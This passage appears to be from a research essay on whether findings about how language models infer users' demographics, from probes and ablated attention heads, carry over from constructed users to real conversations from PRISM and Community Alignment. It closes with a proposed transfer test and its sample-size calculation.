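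Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and tested them on participants whose conversations they had not used for training. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a group's members correctly identified with the share of predictions for that group that are correct. The best scores were about 70 out of 100 for choosing between two equally common groups and about 40 for choosing among all groups.

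They also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer the details from the PRISM conversations. The table compares its F1 scores with those from always guessing the most common group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

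One possible reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues' best probes read the activation after an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", which may have drawn out the information. But their steering probes read the activation at the end of the user's last message and were still 91 to 96 per cent accurate. Although the models and scoring methods also differed, the conversations are the most likely cause of so large a gap.

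Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little by itself. Garg compares a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple properties of the input predict the same label, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe scores 0.96, the words of the conversation alone are enough to score 0.94, and the ceiling is 1. The normalised score is 0.02/0.06, or about 0.33, so the probe has recovered only a third of what the words alone could not predict. Garg reanalysed four influential probing studies, one of them about users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their results, while others held up. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes detected more than the raw text, because accuracy rose in later layers. A more direct test is to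 compare the probes' accuracy with the accuracy possible from the words of the synthetic conversations alone. If the two are close, the probes' accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the user.

### How much a real conversation changes the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured whether models gave different advice to different groups. They added questions to the end of each conversation, 50 in each of five areas: government benefits, medical care, law, politics and starting salaries. The models had to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or a single number. Besides Llama and Gemma, they tested Qwen3.6 27B.

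Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations had much larger effects, and recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another.

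To find what drove these differences, the researchers fitted regressions on the participants' demographics, the conversation's topic, and language measures such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama, for instance, recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower salaries after conversations about tight budgets or job searches.

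The evidence that topic affects salary recommendations is especially good in the Community Alignment data, where the organisers assigned most of the opening prompts at random. Users' backgrounds therefore can't explain why some assigned openings led to higher recommendations than others. In PRISM, people had more freedom to choose what to discuss, so topic can act as a proxy for a user's group. For example, younger participants talked more about job searches, which may help to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations.

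Comparing pairs of PRISM users shows that topic is important, but within limits. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Recommendations to two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by $1,494. A difference in topic widened that gap by $173 to $184, while a difference in group widened it by only $3 to $14. PRISM sorts most conversations into only 22 broad topics, so much of the $1,494 gap could come from narrower differences in subject, from wording, or from something about the individual that no demographic category captures.

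In Neplenbroek and colleagues' results, topic matters more than demographics but explains only a small part of the differences between demographic groups. When they added topic to a regression that already included demographics, the typical influence of the demographic features fell by about 14 per cent.

### Six ways to tell a model who the user is

Constructed users can also differ from one another, depending on how the researcher conveys their identity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues in seven models. Four of the cues either stated the user's gender, race or age or gave a name associated with the group, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were a real conversation from PRISM and one written by a language model. After each cue, the models answered questions from eight tasks, including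 medical advice, political writing and judgements of who was at fault in a quarrel.

The eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 combinations to test. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them, real conversations in 9 and names in the system prompt in only 1. Another cue led to exactly the same differences as real conversations in only two of the nine cases where real conversations produced any. On two tasks, conversation histories often led to lower scores for White than for Black users, but explicit statements had the opposite effect.

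Even the nine differences found with real conversations may be weak evidence of demographic effects. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group and did not control their content. If two of the five conversations from older users happened to be about illness, the model's medical advice could differ by age for that reason alone. Collecting thousands of answers after the same five conversations makes a difference look statistically secure, but those conversations may still not be representative of the group.

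Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic better in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. From the Community Alignment data, they took sets of four conversations that began with the same prompt, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. They compared these histories, as demographic cues, with names, explicit statements of identity and prompts rewritten in African American English. They also used histories from PRISM.

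When asked to infer the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99 per cent of the time from an explicit statement, but all three models tested did so less than 2 per cent of the time from a real conversation. The models' answers changed in almost the same way from question to question for Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same (a correlation of about 0.98). The correlation was only about 0.66 when the group was the same but the kind of cue differed.

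Tonneau and colleagues also found that answers usually followed the race the model inferred more closely than the race the cue was meant to convey. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black, and $238 higher when the cue was associated with Black users. This could mean that comparing people by their true group underestimates the effect of the model's inferences about them, since those are often wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot likewise kept suggesting dresses to a man whom the probes had classified as a woman. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, however, models inferred that a user was Black mainly from explicit statements, so the differences by inferred race may partly reflect the kind of cue.

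A cue can also change a model's answer when its output shows no inference about race. OLMo 2 never classified the writers of African American English as Black, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. If ablating a race direction in such a case changed nothing, the dialect could still be affecting the answer through its vocabulary or grammar.

### Why constructed and real users give different results

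Constructed conversations contain far more evidence about the user than real ones. In Yan and colleagues' cued conversations, for instance, every user turn pointed to the same identity. A real person may ask for help with a spreadsheet for ten turns and reveal nothing about their age or race. This lack of evidence could well explain why models recognised very few Black users from real conversations.

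The evidence in constructed conversations is also unusually stereotyped. Chen and colleagues told the model to "make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", which encourages it to use whatever it associates with men or women. Simulated users match real ones poorly even without such an instruction. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and real people talking to the same models in the same domains. The simulated users drifted towards different topics and differed from the real people on all six measures of conversational behaviour. Real people's conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but simulated users' conversations on that subject were tightly clustered.

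Stereotyped conversations can mislead a search for components even when the model's reaction to them is genuine. If most of the constructed female users discuss skincare and most of the male users discuss cars, patching may find components that carry the topic of the conversation rather than the user's gender. The Kwanzaa cue has the same problem. Those topic components may also matter in real conversations about skincare, whoever the user is.

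The outcomes also differ, since film recommendations leave much more room for adaptation than a salary question that already gives the job, the city and the applicant's experience. Averages can also hide changes. If a history makes a model more likely to recommend a doctor for five symptoms and less likely for five others, the average over all ten can stay the same. The small differences that Neplenbroek and colleagues report are therefore good evidence about demographic gaps in average advice, but they don't show that models adapt little to individual users.

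Zhang and colleagues, who compared real and synthetic conversations, found that human annotators judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases. Language models acting as judges rated the same kind of answer much more favourably. A component could therefore appear to improve personalisation when tested with a constructed user and a model judge, even if it does nothing that a person would value.

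Cue density and stereotyping have the most direct support. Outcome is harder to assess because the studies with the largest and smallest effects used different tasks. Weeber and colleagues, however, tested real and machine-written conversations on the same questions, and the machine-written ones were among the cues that moved answers furthest from the no-cue baseline. This suggests that the conversations matter even when the outcome is the same, although a large change from the baseline doesn't necessarily mean a large difference between groups.

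The real data has serious limits too. Both collections used paid participants, who may not have behaved as they would with their own chatbot. In PRISM, the organisers asked for a discussion of values or a controversial subject in 61 per cent of conversations. In the Community Alignment data, 75 per cent of the English conversations began with a prompt that the participant hadn't written. Neplenbroek and colleagues then took single conversations and added questions that the participants had never asked. A chatbot that remembers months of someone's conversations has much more information about that person, so these results may underestimate how well it can recognise its users.

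### A direct test of transfer

None of these studies locates components on constructed users and then ablates the same components on real users' conversations. Yan and colleagues tested their edits on the constructed conversations, while Zhang and colleagues searched for preference heads directly on real users' texts. A short literature search found no other study that does both steps. The Community Alignment data would suit such a test because participants chose their preferred answer from four, which gives researchers a known target set by the user rather than by a language model acting as judge.

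A direct test could run as follows:

1. Find a set of heads by patching between constructed users. Before looking at any real conversation, fix the list of heads, the ablation method and the measure of success.
2. Select real participants with several conversations. Use some of them to check that a model predicts people's choices better when it has their earlier conversations. Keep the others for the final test.
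3. For each test participant, find another participant whose earlier conversation began with the same prompt and had a similar length.
4. Give the model a new prompt with the participant's own history, with the matched participant's history and with no history. In each case, measure how strongly it favours the answer that the participant chose.
5. Repeat step 4 with the fixed heads ablated, and again with many random sets of heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size.

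The researcher can score a run by subtracting the average log-probability of the three rejected answers from the log-probability of the chosen answer. The personal benefit of a history is the score with the participant's own history minus the score with the matched participant's. Both runs use the same answers, so differences in answer length don't affect the comparison. The table gives invented scores for a case in which the heads transfer.

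| | Own history | Matched history | No history | Personal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Fixed heads ablated | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Random heads ablated | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Ablating the fixed heads removes 80 per cent of the personal benefit, compared with 10 per cent for the random heads. Without a history, both ablations lower the score by the same small amount, so the fixed heads aren't more useful for answering questions in general.

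If the fixed heads failed this test, a second search on the real participants set aside in step 2 would help show whether any small set of heads could have passed. If ablating the heads found in that search removed most of the benefit for the test participants, the search on constructed users had found the wrong components. If neither set worked, personalisation might be spread across too many components, or other heads might compensate for the ablated ones.

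Matching users by opening prompt removes some of the real differences between them, because people differ in the subjects they choose. A model that suggests a harbour town because the user likes sailing is still personalising its answer, though it does so through topic. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with unmatched histories. Heads that matter only in the unmatched test probably carry information about the user's interests, while heads that matter in both tests carry something more, such as preferences about style.

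The test would also need many participants. If the benefit averages δ and has a standard deviation of σ across participants, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 7.84(σ/δ)² participants. When σ is 0.5, an average benefit of 0.10 requires 196 participants, and an average benefit of 0.02 requires 4,900, more than PRISM and the English Community Alignment data have together.
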